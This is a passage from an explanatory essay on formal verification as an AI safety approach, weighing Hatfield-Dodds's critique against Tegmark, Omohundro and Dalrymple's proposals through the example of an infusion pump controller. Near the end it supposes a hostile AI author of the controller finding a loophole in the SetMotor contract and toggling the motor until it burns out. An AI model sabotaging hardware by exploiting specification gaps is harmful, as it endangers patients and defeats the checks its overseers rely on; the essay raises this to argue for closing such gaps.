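Some critics doubt that proofs like this achieve much for AI safety. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) criticised both Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal and the designs of Dalrymple and colleagues. He argues that proving a system safe according to a model of the world only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model is accurate. He would prefer people to study the threats directly. He maintains a popular software-testing tool and broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but he doesn't think it can replace other work on AI safety.

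The pump's layer is a small model of the world. The proof that the controller can't run the pump too fast relies on that model being accurate, for example on `ReadFlow` returning the real flow. Even if the contract describes the pump's design correctly, a factory may have fitted the wrong sensor to the pump beside the bed.

But the new question can be much easier to answer. A technician can check a flow sensor with a measuring cylinder, while nobody can test every possible sequence of radio messages. The contract doesn't have to be exact, either. Suppose it promises only that the real flow is within 10% of the reading *r*:

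0.9*r* ≤ real flow ≤ 1.1*r*

If the controller keeps *r* at or below 4.5, the real flow is at most 4.95, within the limit of 5. The pump can also compare the reading with the motor's speed while it runs and sound an alarm if they don't match. This supports Dalrymple and colleagues' argument for stating assumptions about the world openly.

The critics have a stronger case when a specification covers more of the world. Hatfield-Dodds thought Tegmark and Omohundro wanted DNA synthesis machines to prove that their output is safe for humans, and said this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Tegmark and Omohundro's paper describes a weaker requirement, that a machine provably cannot make certain pathogens. Omohundro has since explained that the machine would only have to check each sequence against an expert-approved list. Proving that a machine obeys such a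 list is far easier because it doesn't require a model of the human body. Similarly, a team can reasonably try to prove that the pump's controller never requests more than 5 millilitres per hour, but not that the pump never harms a patient, because a safe dose depends on the patient.

Tegmark and Omohundro's concern about capable adversaries is a good reason to want a proof of the controller. An attacker can search for a radio message that the testers never tried, whereas a proof covers every message. But an AI that writes the controller can also search for gaps in the layer's contracts. For example, `SetMotor` limits the motor's speed but not how often a program may change it. A hostile controller could start and stop the motor a thousand times a second until it burned out, without ever violating the precondition. Contracts that are good enough for well-meaning engineers may be too loose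 for an untrusted author. The pump's team would have to look for such gaps with the kind of threat modelling that Hatfield-Dodds recommends, and close this one by limiting how often the controller may call `SetMotor`.
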